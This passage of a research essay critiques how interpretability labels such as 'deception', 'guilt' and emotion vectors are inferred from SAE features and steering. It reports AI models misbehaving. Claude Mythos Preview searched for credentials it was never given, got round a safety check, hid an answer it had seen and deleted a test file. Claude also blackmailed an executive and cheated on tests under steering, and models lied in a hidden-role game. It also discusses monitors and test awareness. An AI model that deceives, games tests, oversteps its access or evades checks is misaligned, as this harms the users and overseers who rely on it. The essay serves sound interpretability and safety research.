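Disclaimers became much rarer when the feature was strengthened, although its label suggests there should be more of them, or at least no fewer. At +500 the model took on a contemplative voice and wrote that it was pondering "the nature of thought". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the feature only near its usual strength.

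The last column shows the problem with this, because only 12 of 96 answers at +500 were intact, meaning that they never repeated a run of five words and had a reasonably varied vocabulary. Most of the others kept repeating the same phrases about pondering. The usual detector for broken text, which looks for faults such as a word repeated many times in a row, flagged none of them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen deserve credit for adding the stricter measure, which weakened their own result and probably applies to many earlier steering studies. Other text did replace the disclaimers, but only a minority of the answers were fluent text in a new voice.

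The Gemma-2-2B-it results are cleaner. Moderately suppressing a feature with a similar label left 89 percent of the answers intact. It raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6 to 100 percent and lowered the share with disclaimers from 97.2 to 61.1 percent. The label would lead one to expect fewer disclaimers, and most answers still had one. The "we" voice is an unexpected side effect, but it is weaker evidence against the label than the Qwen result, which contradicts the label but comes from mostly broken text.

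The original label may also have been a poor one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen later gave Claude Opus 4.7 four of the texts that most strongly activated the Qwen feature, without showing it the earlier label. In two separate attempts, it produced labels about introspection and personal growth, with no mention of disclaimers. Someone who had called the feature "introspection" from the start would not have been very surprised by the contemplative voice.

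It is also unclear how common such changes are. The researchers set a rule in advance and applied it to 50 Qwen features and 12,000 pieces of text. It flagged one feature, whose output turned out to be fragments separated by commas. They attribute the lack of further cases to the tendency of Qwen's text to break down at the strengths needed to change its voice. They give no estimate for features in general.

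The rows of the grid test whether a feature behaves differently when combined with others. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used the disclaimer feature and two others, labelled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder/cosmos". The three features' directions were nearly at right angles to one another. When any one of them was suppressed at a strength of 500, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup or explain how to change a tyre. When all three were suppressed, some answers kept the layout of a recipe or a set of instructions but were filled with invented codes such as "(CCL)". A strict detector found this pattern in 7 of 72 answers.

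Pushing along three directions at once disturbs the model more than pushing along one, so the researchers compared the result with 50 random directions at about the same total disturbance. The detector flagged 6 of 2,400 answers, most of them false alarms such as "fiscal year (FY)". Five other sets of three features, matched for size, produced no invented codes in 360 answers. However, the random directions did plenty of other harm, leaving only 13 percent of answers intact, compared with 11 percent for the three features. The counts of 7 and 6 therefore measure only invented codes, not overall damage.

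The comparison with single features is less decisive. When the researchers suppressed only the philosophy feature, at about the same total disturbance, the detector flagged 1 of 90 answers, and the margins of error for the two rates overlap slightly. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, suppressing one feature at the matched strength did about as much harm as suppressing three. In all three models, however, pushing along features could damage unrelated tasks more than pushing equally hard along random directions.

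Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiment does not quite support their inference that the three Qwen features are jointly necessary for filling an answer with sensible content, a role that none of the features' labels suggests. They had selected the features for being more active in introspective answers than in recipes and repair instructions, so there was probably little activity to remove from a recipe. They suppressed each feature by subtracting a fixed amount of its direction at every token, whether or not the feature was active. This can push the activity well below zero, to values that the SAE's equations never produce. Testing whether the model needs the three features to write a recipe would require setting them to zero and checking whether the recipes get worse.

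## What was concluded from features labelled deception and manipulation

A label such as "deception" can become part of an argument about whether a model lies, or even whether it is conscious, while a label such as "AI self-disclaimer" matters mostly to the people who study the feature. In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers used an SAE made by Goodfire to steer features of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Both used a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". One group suggested that features like this one control the model's honesty, while the other concluded that they are no use for controlling its lies.

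### Asking Llama whether it is conscious

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) gave seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google an opening prompt that told them to focus on their own focus, keep feeding their output back into their input and avoid abstract, third-person explanations. They then asked each model what its direct experience was, if it had any. Six of the models each reported an experience in at least 96 percent of 50 trials, and the seventh did so in 66 percent. When the opening prompt was about Roman history or theories of consciousness, or when there was no opening prompt, all but one of the models almost always denied having any experience.

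To find out whether these reports were roleplay, Berg and colleagues used Llama, whose internal activity they could change. They collected features with labels about deception or roleplay. In each trial, they suppressed or amplified two to four of these features, chosen at random, and gave Llama the prompt about focus. They then asked whether it was subjectively conscious, telling it to answer as honestly as possible. Llama said yes in 96 percent of trials with the features suppressed and 16 percent with them amplified, with 50 trials per condition. Steering six of the features one at a time, with ten runs at each strength, produced a similar pattern.

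They then steered the same features while Llama answered TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A judge model rated 44 percent of the answers truthful with the features suppressed and 20 percent with them amplified. The share of truthful answers was higher with suppression in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare.

Berg and colleagues conclude that the features may belong to a general "honesty axis", and that models "may be roleplaying their denials of experience rather than their affirmations". They do not claim that any current model is conscious, but they warn that training models to deny experience could teach them to hide their internal states and make them harder to monitor. The news site The Decoder treated the label as a fact about Llama when it described the features as ones that raise or lower "the model's tendency to role-play or deceive".

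### The premise that comes from the label

The argument has four steps:

1. Llama says it is conscious far more often with these features suppressed than with them amplified.
2. These features make Llama play a part, or say things that it internally represents as false.
3. Llama's answers are therefore more honest when the features are suppressed.
4. "Yes" is therefore closer to Llama's honest answer than "no".

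The experiment establishes step 1, and the difference is much too large to be chance. Step 2 comes from the labels. If the features had only index numbers, like McDermott's G0034, the result would be that suppressing a few of them makes Llama answer yes to a question about consciousness, and nobody would infer anything about honesty from that.

Automatic labels usually describe only what activates a feature, so a feature for "acts of deception and dishonesty" might activate on news about fraud and have little to do with Llama's own truthfulness. Another of the six labels, "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature", seems to describe prompts in which a user asks a chatbot to pretend to be human.

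AE Studio, the company where the three researchers work, makes the same argument in reverse on its website: if the reports of experience were simple roleplay, amplifying the deception features should have produced more such reports. This argument also depends on step 2, which Berg and colleagues weaken when they discuss the study's limits. They allow that a model might describe experiences by imitating human writing without internally treating this as roleplay, in which case the roleplay features would not be involved. Suppressing those features would then not remove the imitation, so the "yes" answers could be imitation too.

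TruthfulQA is the best evidence for step 2 that does not come from the labels, but it has several weaknesses. The judge had to call every answer "truthful" or "deceptive", so it could not record an honest mistake, and a model that repeats a popular misconception is usually just wrong. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes the general point that an intervention can change how truthful a model's output is without showing that the model prefers false answers because they mislead someone.

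The study also gives no TruthfulQA score for Llama without steering. Berg and colleagues write that suppressing the features increased accuracy, but they compared suppression only with amplification. If Llama normally scores 44 percent, as it did under suppression, then suppression had no effect and only amplification changed accuracy, by lowering it. If Llama normally scores higher, both interventions lowered accuracy.

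Even if the gain is real, it is on questions with known answers. Whether Llama is conscious has no known answer, so the two results are connected only by the assumption that the features have the same function in both. The word "deception" makes this assumption seem natural.

Berg and colleagues tested one simpler explanation, that suppressing the features undoes a model's training to avoid certain kinds of answer. They steered Llama on violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm prompts, with 20 trials of each. When they suppressed the features, the average ratings for harmful content stayed between 1.00 and 1.35 on a five-point scale. This is decent evidence against a general loss of restraint, though a model could lose its trained answer about consciousness and keep its other restraints. Amplifying the features raised the toxicity rating from 1.00 to 2.05, which is hard to explain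 if the features affect only honesty.

### Other explanations for the same answers

Suppression might make Llama more willing to go along with whatever the prompt has set up. Some of the "yes" answers read like a continuation of the exercise, for example "Focus on the present state. Yes." Suppression can't simply make Llama more agreeable, because Llama never reported an experience after the history prompt, the consciousness prompt or no prompt, in 20 trials of each.

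Two of Llama's denials under amplification describe its awareness as fake. In one, it calls itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", and in the other it says its words are "a fabrication of awareness". Strengthening a feature about coffee tends to make a model write about coffee, so strengthening features about deception may make it write about fakery. A model writing about fakery will probably deny being conscious.

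Suppressing the deception features could also weaken the AI assistant character that Llama has learned to play, making Llama talk more like a person. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) gives some support for this. When the researchers pushed three smaller models towards claiming consciousness, other human-like beliefs and values also returned. If suppressing the deception features has the same side effects, a change of character would explain more of the evidence than a change in honesty.

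These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What the steering would do | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Suppression stops Llama saying what it represents as false | Give Llama a fact that it has reason to hide, and see whether it admits it |
| Agreement | Suppression makes "yes" more likely after this prompt | Ask instead whether Llama is free of any experience |
| Following the exercise | Suppression keeps Llama within whatever the prompt has set up | Use a similar prompt about being a lighthouse, then ask whether Llama is one |
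| Change of character | Suppression weakens the AI assistant character | Ask whether Llama had a childhood |
| Topic | Amplification brings fakery to mind | Ask whether a genuine banknote is genuine |
| General disturbance | Any equally strong push would do the same | Steer with randomly chosen features |

The last test is the easiest to run, but Berg and colleagues report no control with random features, and nobody seems to have published an independent replication.

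### The same label in a game of lying

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had already come close to running the test for honesty. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to hidden teams. Each model read an invented record of five rounds in which it was secretly the leader of the smaller team. In the sixth round, the other players demanded to know which team it was on, and it had to reply in a speech. Telling the truth would probably lose it the game, and nobody enforced the rule against lying.

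All 38 models lied at least once. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of its 10 trials. The prompt told the model to play ruthlessly to win, and DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out any claim about spontaneous lying. Shkolnikov compares such cases to a person who has to read out a misleading script. The listener may be deceived, but whoever wrote the script planned the deception.

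DeLeeuw and colleagues first looked at features in Google's Gemma 2. Those labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the deceptive examples. One labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. Some of the examples came from an earlier study in which GPT-4 concealed insider trading, so for those the SAE recorded Gemma's activations as it processed another model's lie.

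They then used Goodfire's SAE to steer Llama with more than 100 hand-picked features in a snails-and-slugs version of the game. Llama kept claiming to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs, even with the deception features at their minimum. Setting "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to its minimum or maximum made no difference. Suppressing a feature for bananas did stop Llama mentioning bananas, so the steering was working.

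This casts doubt on step 2. The prompt stated Llama's true role, so if the feature made Llama say things it represented as false, suppressing it should have produced at least some confessions. The two groups probably used the same feature, although different features can share a label. The result is a better test of honesty than the question about consciousness because the true answer is known.

DeLeeuw and colleagues' result is not conclusive, however. They give no count of runs for each feature and describe the work as preliminary. They mostly steered one feature at a time, whereas Berg and colleagues' main result came from suppressing several together. When DeLeeuw and colleagues suppressed three at once, Llama sometimes stopped lying, but its text became badly incoherent. Bluffing is also part of playing the game well, and a feature might influence other lies without affecting bluffs.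 The obvious next experiment is to repeat the game with the feature combinations and steering strengths that produced the claims of consciousness.

A feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced one of the few exceptions. With the feature at its maximum, Llama admitted its role in a guilty speech that resembled a public apology. By the reasoning in the four steps, this would make it an honesty feature. More likely, a more formal style led Llama into a kind of speech in which people confess. A feature can evidently change whether a model tells the truth by changing the genre it is writing in, and the features that made Llama say it was conscious could have worked the same way.

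DeLeeuw and colleagues also read too much into the labels, in the opposite direction. Their subtitle calls current safety tools "blind", but the feature for secrecy was active, and secrecy is a fair description of hiding one's team. Someone who searched only for "deception" would have missed it. The labels on the inactive features may be accurate for news reports and novels about deceit, which a party game may not resemble. A more informative test would compare the features active when Llama says "I am a Snail" as a lie with those active when it says so truthfully.

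In their other experiment, which used features without labels, they gave 149 prompts about insider trading to Llama and found that its feature activity differed depending on whether it made the trade or refused. They describe this as separating deceptive from compliant responses, but a model can make an illegal trade without lying about it. In a smaller Llama, the features that differed most had labels like "Financial trading transactions" and "Securities market regulation", so the difference may show only that some of the texts contained more about trading. Leaving the features unlabelled did not prevent a naming error, because the researchers applied the word "deceptive" to the comparison instead.

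*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* makes a closer comparison, between concealing and confessing in a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward and hide that it was doing so. The difference also appeared in a second release of the data when the analysis covered only the model's own replies, but it disappeared when the analysis averaged over whole conversations. Comparison with the original Llama showed that the training had created some of the differences in features, while others came from ordinary language patterns that the training had strengthened. A label like "concealment" would not distinguish between the two.

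### Keeping a secret as deception

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) uses the word "deception" for the much milder act of withholding a secret. Lim, Leow and Chia gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a secret key, told it to keep the key hidden, and then asked for it. They counted any answer that did not reveal the key as deceptive. This standard would also count ordinary confidentiality as deception, such as a bank clerk refusing to read out a customer's PIN.

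Lim and colleagues used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a neuron layer's output from its input. This lets researchers trace how features in one layer influence features in later ones. They started from prompt words such as "private" and "confidential" and followed the links to features with names related to secrecy, concealment or negation. They added a feature to a list of "deception features" if steering it changed whether the model revealed the key.

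Only two of the list's 112 entries have "deception" in their names. The most common name is "secret". Others include "Negation", "data privacy" and "Access and permissions", and several are even called "reveal" or "disclosure". Four of the entries are repeats. One feature appears under three names in the same table, "secret", "secrets/confidentiality" and "secrets and confidentiality", which is an example of the jangle fallacy.

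Lim and colleagues steered the ten features that appeared in the most prompts. Suppressing them made the model reveal the key in every case where it had previously hidden it. Amplifying them made it hide the key in 21 percent of the cases where it had previously revealed it, but also made it reveal the key in half the cases where it had previously hidden it. If these were features for deception, or even for secrecy, amplifying them should not have made the model reveal a key it had previously hidden.

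The steering was also very strong. To suppress a feature with strength x, the researchers subtracted 5x, which leaves

x − 5x = −4x

A feature's strength is normally never below zero, so this does much more than switch the feature off.

The controls came from the same list. The researchers compared the top ten with 100 random sets of ten other "deception features" and found that the top ten had a larger effect. They then singled out two of the ten, "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality". Suppressing this pair made the model reveal the key in all cases, compared with an average of 45.8 percent for pairs of the remaining eight. These comparisons show that some features related to secrecy matter more than others. They can't show whether such features matter more than unrelated ones, such as those for punctuation, because the controls included none.

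Lim and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard definition of a deception feature and that their selection may be biased. They still hope the method will help security teams detect malicious behaviour. A monitor built from these features would probably go off whenever an assistant correctly kept a password confidential. Calling them "confidentiality features" would have made this problem obvious.

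### "Manipulation" and "guilt" in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, uses labels to describe what the model was representing while it misbehaved. Most of the incidents in the analysis come from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic restricted the model to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities.

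The researchers listed concepts in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and used pairs of contrasting texts to find SAE features for each. They then measured these features on samples of transcripts from the model's training and flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activity was in the top 1 percent relative to a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and a filter removed the groups in which a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about manipulation or writing a story about it. People reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups.

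The filter is sensible, but it makes the published examples poor evidence that the labels are accurate, because it mostly keeps cases where the model's behaviour already seemed to fit the label. The card does not report how many groups the filter removed, which would have given some idea of how often a feature was active for other reasons.

In one example, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched for files that might show how its work would be scored. In another, the model had to delete some files but lacked the tool to do so because of a bug, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered emptying them. Anthropic infers that the model represented this as morally wrong, and worries that rewarding the model anyway could teach it to ignore other restrictions.

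The worry is reasonable if the inference is correct, but emptying the files was a valid solution to the task, so it isn't clear why the model would feel guilty. The feature might instead respond to destroying someone's work, or to any awkward workaround. One way to check would be to give the model the same task with explicit permission to empty the files. If the feature were still as active, "guilt" would be a poor label for it.

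Anthropic is more cautious about a case in which a safety check blocked the model from including a risky setting in a script. The model agreed that the check was right, then planned to have the user add the setting later. Features related to secrecy, evasion and policy violations were active, although the model's text mentioned none of these. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the model getting round a check, but did not show that it thought this was wrong. Other evidence suggested that it considered the workaround legitimate. The same caution would be appropriate for the "guilt" feature.

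In one incident, the model searched for login credentials that nobody had given it, and a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Steering the model by amplifying this feature made the search much less common, because the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Someone going by the label might expect amplification to make the model more reckless. Suppressing the feature also made the search less common, because the model carried on with ordinary methods and didn't consider the risky one. In some other cases, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification reduced it.

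Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad. Under this explanation, a small increase in the feature introduces the idea of the action, while a large increase triggers a refusal. As support, the card reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all negative, with "hateful" the closest. The overlap is slight, as the cosine similarity for the top three was only 0.13, but the refusals make the explanation plausible.

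The label accurately describes when the feature is active but leads to the wrong prediction about steering. Something similar may have happened in Llama. If amplifying deception features makes a model more guarded, it could fall back on a standard denial of consciousness. This would look like the effect that Berg and colleagues found, even though the denial would not be a lie.

### Summaries that may be made up

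The card also uses activation verbalizers, which don't require labelled features. Anthropic trained an earlier version of the model to summarize in ordinary language what the activity at a single token means. A summary can describe a complicated state more fully than a fixed label of a few words, but when it is fluent, it is even easier to read too much into. Anthropic warns that verbalizers may confabulate, for example by inventing details of the context. It treats a concept as solidly supported if the summaries mention it consistently, especially across several tokens.

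Consistent descriptions across neighbouring tokens are better evidence against random errors than against systematic ones. The tokens share most of their context, and the same verbalizer describes all of them, so if it tends to describe a certain kind of situation as a test, it will probably do so repeatedly.

Anthropic used verbalizers to look for signs that the model recognised tests without mentioning it. In simulated safety tests, 7.6 percent of the model's turns showed some awareness of being in a test, and in most of these the model's text did not mention it. Only seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside the company showed any. This comparison rules out a verbalizer that finds tests everywhere. However, the simulated tests involved situations such as shutdown threats and dangerous requests, while the real sessions were mostly ordinary work. The card notes that false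 signs of awareness might be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

The researchers also built a probe, a direction meant to separate texts that describe a test from texts that don't. Its results correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's, though two measures of the same thing should agree more closely. Anthropic describes the probe as noisy. The card's detailed examples come from conversations that both methods flagged, which is sensible but doesn't settle which method to trust when they disagree.

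That question came up when the model deleted a test file to complete a programming task. On about 10 percent of the tokens, the verbalizer's summaries mentioned someone grading the work. The SAE's active features included some for rule-breaking but none for graders. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suggested that the SAE was too small to have learned a feature for graders, which may well be right, since small SAEs do miss things. But the task instructions mentioned a reward, so the summaries may partly reflect that wording. According to the card, nobody tested whether thoughts about a grader affected what the model did.

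### Labels as leads

The best defence of this kind of work is that researchers only need a label to decide where to look. Nobody can read all of a model's training transcripts, but researchers can use a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" to pick out a few worth reading. A reviewer wastes some time if the label is wrong, but if the model did something bad, the transcript usually shows it, whatever the feature is called.

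One incident in the card shows how labels and transcripts can support each other. The model was told not to look at certain records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it ran a search that was too broad and saw the answer by accident. It then submitted the answer without mentioning this, and reported a wider margin of error than it needed to avoid looking suspicious. The model's written reasoning gives this motive, so the evidence of concealment doesn't depend on any label. The labels also suggest that the search was an accident, because no worrying features were active when the model wrote it, but features related to cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared. Badly wrong labels would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

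Anthropic also used controls when it studied the effects of a model knowing about a test. The researchers suppressed three named directions related to tests and monitoring, then compared the results with those from suppressing directions made from pairs of irrelevant sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Suppressing the named directions moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly helping people with harmful requests, and the controls had smaller or no clear effects. The same control in the Llama study would have made its conclusion much easier to assess.

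The defence works less well when researchers rely on a feature being inactive. In DeLeeuw and colleagues' game, most of the features labelled as deception were inactive while the models lied, so the lack of an active deception feature is weak evidence that a model was honest. Reading flagged transcripts can't reveal this problem, because the transcripts that the features missed aren't flagged. Labels can also go out of date. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed as training went on, so a label that passes a steering test on one version of a model needs testing again on the next.

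## Steering vectors, which are named before they are found

Researchers label an SAE feature after training produces it, but they choose the name of a steering vector, such as an "honesty vector", before the vector exists. This avoids having to guess what a list of texts has in common. But the calculation produces a vector whatever the contrasting examples contain, so the planned name may not fit it.

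### What a difference of means picks up

The usual calculation is the difference of means, which Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) define in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* as

v = average activity on positive examples − average activity on negative examples

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, and whatever differs between them on average stays in.

Suppose the honest examples also happen to be more formal, because the invented lies are chattier. Let h and f be perpendicular directions of length 1 for honesty and formality, and let c stand for everything the two sets share. If the averages are

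honest examples: c + 2h + 1.5f
dishonest examples: c

then v = 2h + 1.5f, which has a length of 2.5. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with honesty and 0.6 with formality, but its name mentions only honesty.

Steering with this vector would make the model more formal as well as more honest. Using it as a lie detector would be worse. If we leave out c, a casual true remark with activity 2h would score 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and a very formal lie with activity 3f would score 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so the detector would rate the lie as more honest.

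Adding more examples of the same kind would only estimate the same mixture more precisely. The researcher could instead make half of each set formal, so that formality cancels out, or find a direction for formality and subtract v's component along it, but both remedies require the researcher to have thought of formality.

Even a clear side effect may not show that a vector is mixed. Hiramatsu and colleagues mention a 2023 finding by Andy Zou and colleagues that steering with a "happiness" vector can make a model comply with harmful requests. Perhaps the happy examples were also more obliging, and the vector encodes both traits. Or perhaps happy characters in the model's training data say yes more often, in which case the name is right and the side effect comes from happiness.

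### When steering fails

Some steering vectors barely work. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering worked better when the pairs of examples differed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector. Braun attributes the failures to a single direction being a poor approximation of some behaviours. If so, a name can describe a behaviour well even when no single vector corresponds to it.

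Braun also computed vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument about directions that have no effect on the output could explain this, but the vectors could also be different mixtures that each contain enough of the behaviour to steer it.

A way of predicting which vectors will work comes from Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They divide the squared length of the vector by the spread of the examples around their averages:

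‖v‖² / (spread of positive examples + spread of negative examples)

Across six models and 38 datasets, this score correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering changed the model's answers. In artificial data where the researchers knew the true direction, it correlated at 0.91 with how closely the vector matched that direction.

A vector can score highly because of something other than the property it is named for. The artificial data did not test for this, because only the true direction differed systematically between the two sets and everything else was random noise. In the honesty example, formality raises ‖v‖² from 4 to 6.25. If the spread stays the same, the score rises by 56 percent, even though the vector is now a worse measure of honesty. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that other factors in the examples can contaminate a vector. But they tested each vector on questions from the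 same dataset its examples came from, where the same contamination would probably improve its results.

### One description for the examples, the judge and the title

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues automated this process for character traits such as sycophancy and called the results persona vectors. Several later systems work in the same way. *PERSONA* (2026) has a language model write the contrasting prompts, test questions and scoring rubric from a description of the trait. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows Chen and colleagues in using a judge model to discard any response that scores below 50 out of 100 for the trait or for coherence. The vector is the difference between the averages of the remaining responses.

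This is efficient, but it is circular if the same description guides the examples, the judge and the title. Suppose the trait is "evil", and the model that writes the prompts writes them for theatrical villains. The judge applies the same idea of evil and gives the villains high scores. The vector then makes the model talk like a theatrical villain, the judge scores the output as evil, and the researchers report a working "evil vector". Nothing in the process would reveal that the vector has no effect on whether the model quietly embezzles money.

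Some published checks of whether a vector matches its name still rely on language models' idea of the trait. *PERSONA* reports that its vectors work about as well when a different language model writes the prompts, so the results don't depend on one model's writing habits. But language models learn what "evil" means from much the same books and websites. *Neural Transparency* (2025) had Claude Haiku write prompts that expressed each trait at five levels, then found that the vector's readings rose with the level. A vector that tracked theatrical villainy rather than evil would also pass this test if Haiku's more evil prompts were more theatrical.

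### Saying and doing

A much better check is to measure something that the trait description did not help to create. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares nine ways of making a "risk-taking" vector, including the persona-vector method, on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered two questionnaires and played two games, in which they chose how many cards to flip or how far to pump up a balloon before stopping. Going further could earn more but risked a loss.

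The researchers compared each vector's effect with the effects of random directions. The table gives the typical effects in standard deviations of the random directions' effects, and the researchers counted a vector as working only if its effect was above 3.5.

| Source of the vector | Effect on play | Effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (risk) |
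| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles of risk-taking people | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors made from descriptions of people changed what the models said about themselves in questionnaires, but did not change how the models played in any of the 40 combinations of method, model and game. A researcher who used only the questionnaires would have had good evidence for a "risk-taking vector" that had no effect on the risks a model took.

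Vectors made from the model's own choices had a large effect on play, but only 7 percent of that effect carried over to the other game. "Card-flipping" would be a safer name for one of these vectors than "risk-taking".

The instructions seemed to produce vectors that worked on both measures. However, one instruction told the model to flip as many cards as possible, so the vector could have picked up a preference for large numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for such surface cues, the instruction vectors kept only 32 percent of their effect on play, compared with 74 percent for the vectors made from choices. This is the problem of honesty and formality in a real experiment. But taking a risk in that game means flipping more cards, so the correction may also have removed some of the risk-taking.

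The researchers could make a model describe itself as cautious while playing recklessly, or the reverse, by adding one vector that affected play and subtracting another that affected questionnaire answers. Such combinations pushed self-descriptions and play in opposite directions in 69 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model. The researchers studied only one trait and single decisions, so we can't assume every persona vector has the same weakness. But anyone who names a vector after a trait should test it on behaviour before using it to predict behaviour.

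### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most thorough study of named vectors so far is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started from a list of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, more than 200,000 in all. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, dialogue and bodily sensations.

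To make the vector for an emotion, the researchers averaged Claude's activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The stories for each emotion covered the same 100 topics, so differences in topic should mostly cancel out. They also subtracted the main directions in which activity varied during neutral conversations. This can remove some confounds without anyone having to name them, though the researchers think others probably remain.

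The vectors passed several tests on text outside the stories. In one, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers. The rest of the message was identical and cheerful, so the vector must respond to more than frightened language.

The researchers then looked for the main directions in which the 171 vectors differed. The first accounted for 26 percent of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15 percent and separated serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions on these axes correlated at 0.81 with ratings of pleasure and 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore read the axes as valence and arousal, two dimensions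 psychologists often use to organise emotions.

The name "valence" has more support than "arousal". *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) repeated the analysis in two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and found peak correlations with valence of 0.76 and 0.83. The correlation with arousal reached 0.45 with stories written by Gemma but stayed below 0.21 with stories written by Apertus, whichever model the researchers were examining. Someone who had used only Apertus's stories might well have given the second axis a different name.

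### What the emotion vectors changed

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude with the vectors. In one test, Claude plays an AI assistant that learns from company emails that a new system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. Without steering, the early version blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of trials. Moderate steering towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72 percent, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to zero. Steering away from "calm" raised it to 66 percent. Different vectors of the same strength had opposite effects, so general disruption of the model can't explain the results.

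In another experiment, Claude had to write code that would pass a set of impossible tests. It cheated in about 5 percent of attempts when the researchers steered it strongly away from "desperate" and in about 70 percent when they steered it strongly towards "desperate". In one example, the text showed no sign of desperation, so the vector did more than make Claude write desperate prose.

The name "valence" would not have helped much in predicting the blackmail results. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both made blackmail less common. Steering away from "nervous" made it more common, apparently because Claude expressed fewer moral doubts. Strong steering towards "angry" reduced blackmail because Claude revealed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat.

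Valence predicted Claude's preferences much better. The researchers had Claude choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used for chess players. Steering with "blissful" while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Valence is therefore a useful summary for some purposes, but it leaves out whatever makes desperation and sadness so different in the blackmail test.

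### How far the word "emotion" goes

Sofroniew and colleagues write about "emotion concepts" and "functional emotions" and say their results do not show that Claude feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly treats the evidence as support for emotion concepts but not for complete artificial emotions.

The word "emotion" alone would hide some differences between these vectors and human emotions. A person who gets terrible news usually stays sad for a while, but these vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The same vectors also respond to the feelings of the user, Claude and characters in stories, so an active "desperate" vector doesn't by itself mean that Claude is in a desperate situation.

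The researchers also tried to find a direction for a speaker's lasting emotional state, including emotions the speaker was hiding. They trained a classifier on dialogues written for the purpose. It chose the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. They then ran the classifier on ordinary documents instead of announcing a "hidden emotion" direction, and found that the passages it responded to most had little emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. This was a good check, and it shows that a high score on held-out examples is not enough to establish what a classifier has learned when the same process wrote all the examples.

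### Human trait structure in Qwen

Personality traits give a similar match with human judgments. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an online quiz in which 3.4 million people rated fictional characters on scales such as "cold" to "warm". Two scales are closely related in people's minds if the same characters tend to score high on both. The researchers calculated this correlation for all 73,920 pairs of 385 scales.

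They then made a vector for each scale in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. The model answered questions about everyday situations while playing characters from each end of the scale, and the vector was the difference between its average activations for the two ends. They correlated every pair of vectors, and the resulting table correlated with the human one at 0.765. Leaving out comparisons between near-synonyms lowered this only to 0.708, so the match was not just due to words like "friendly" and "warm" having similar vectors.

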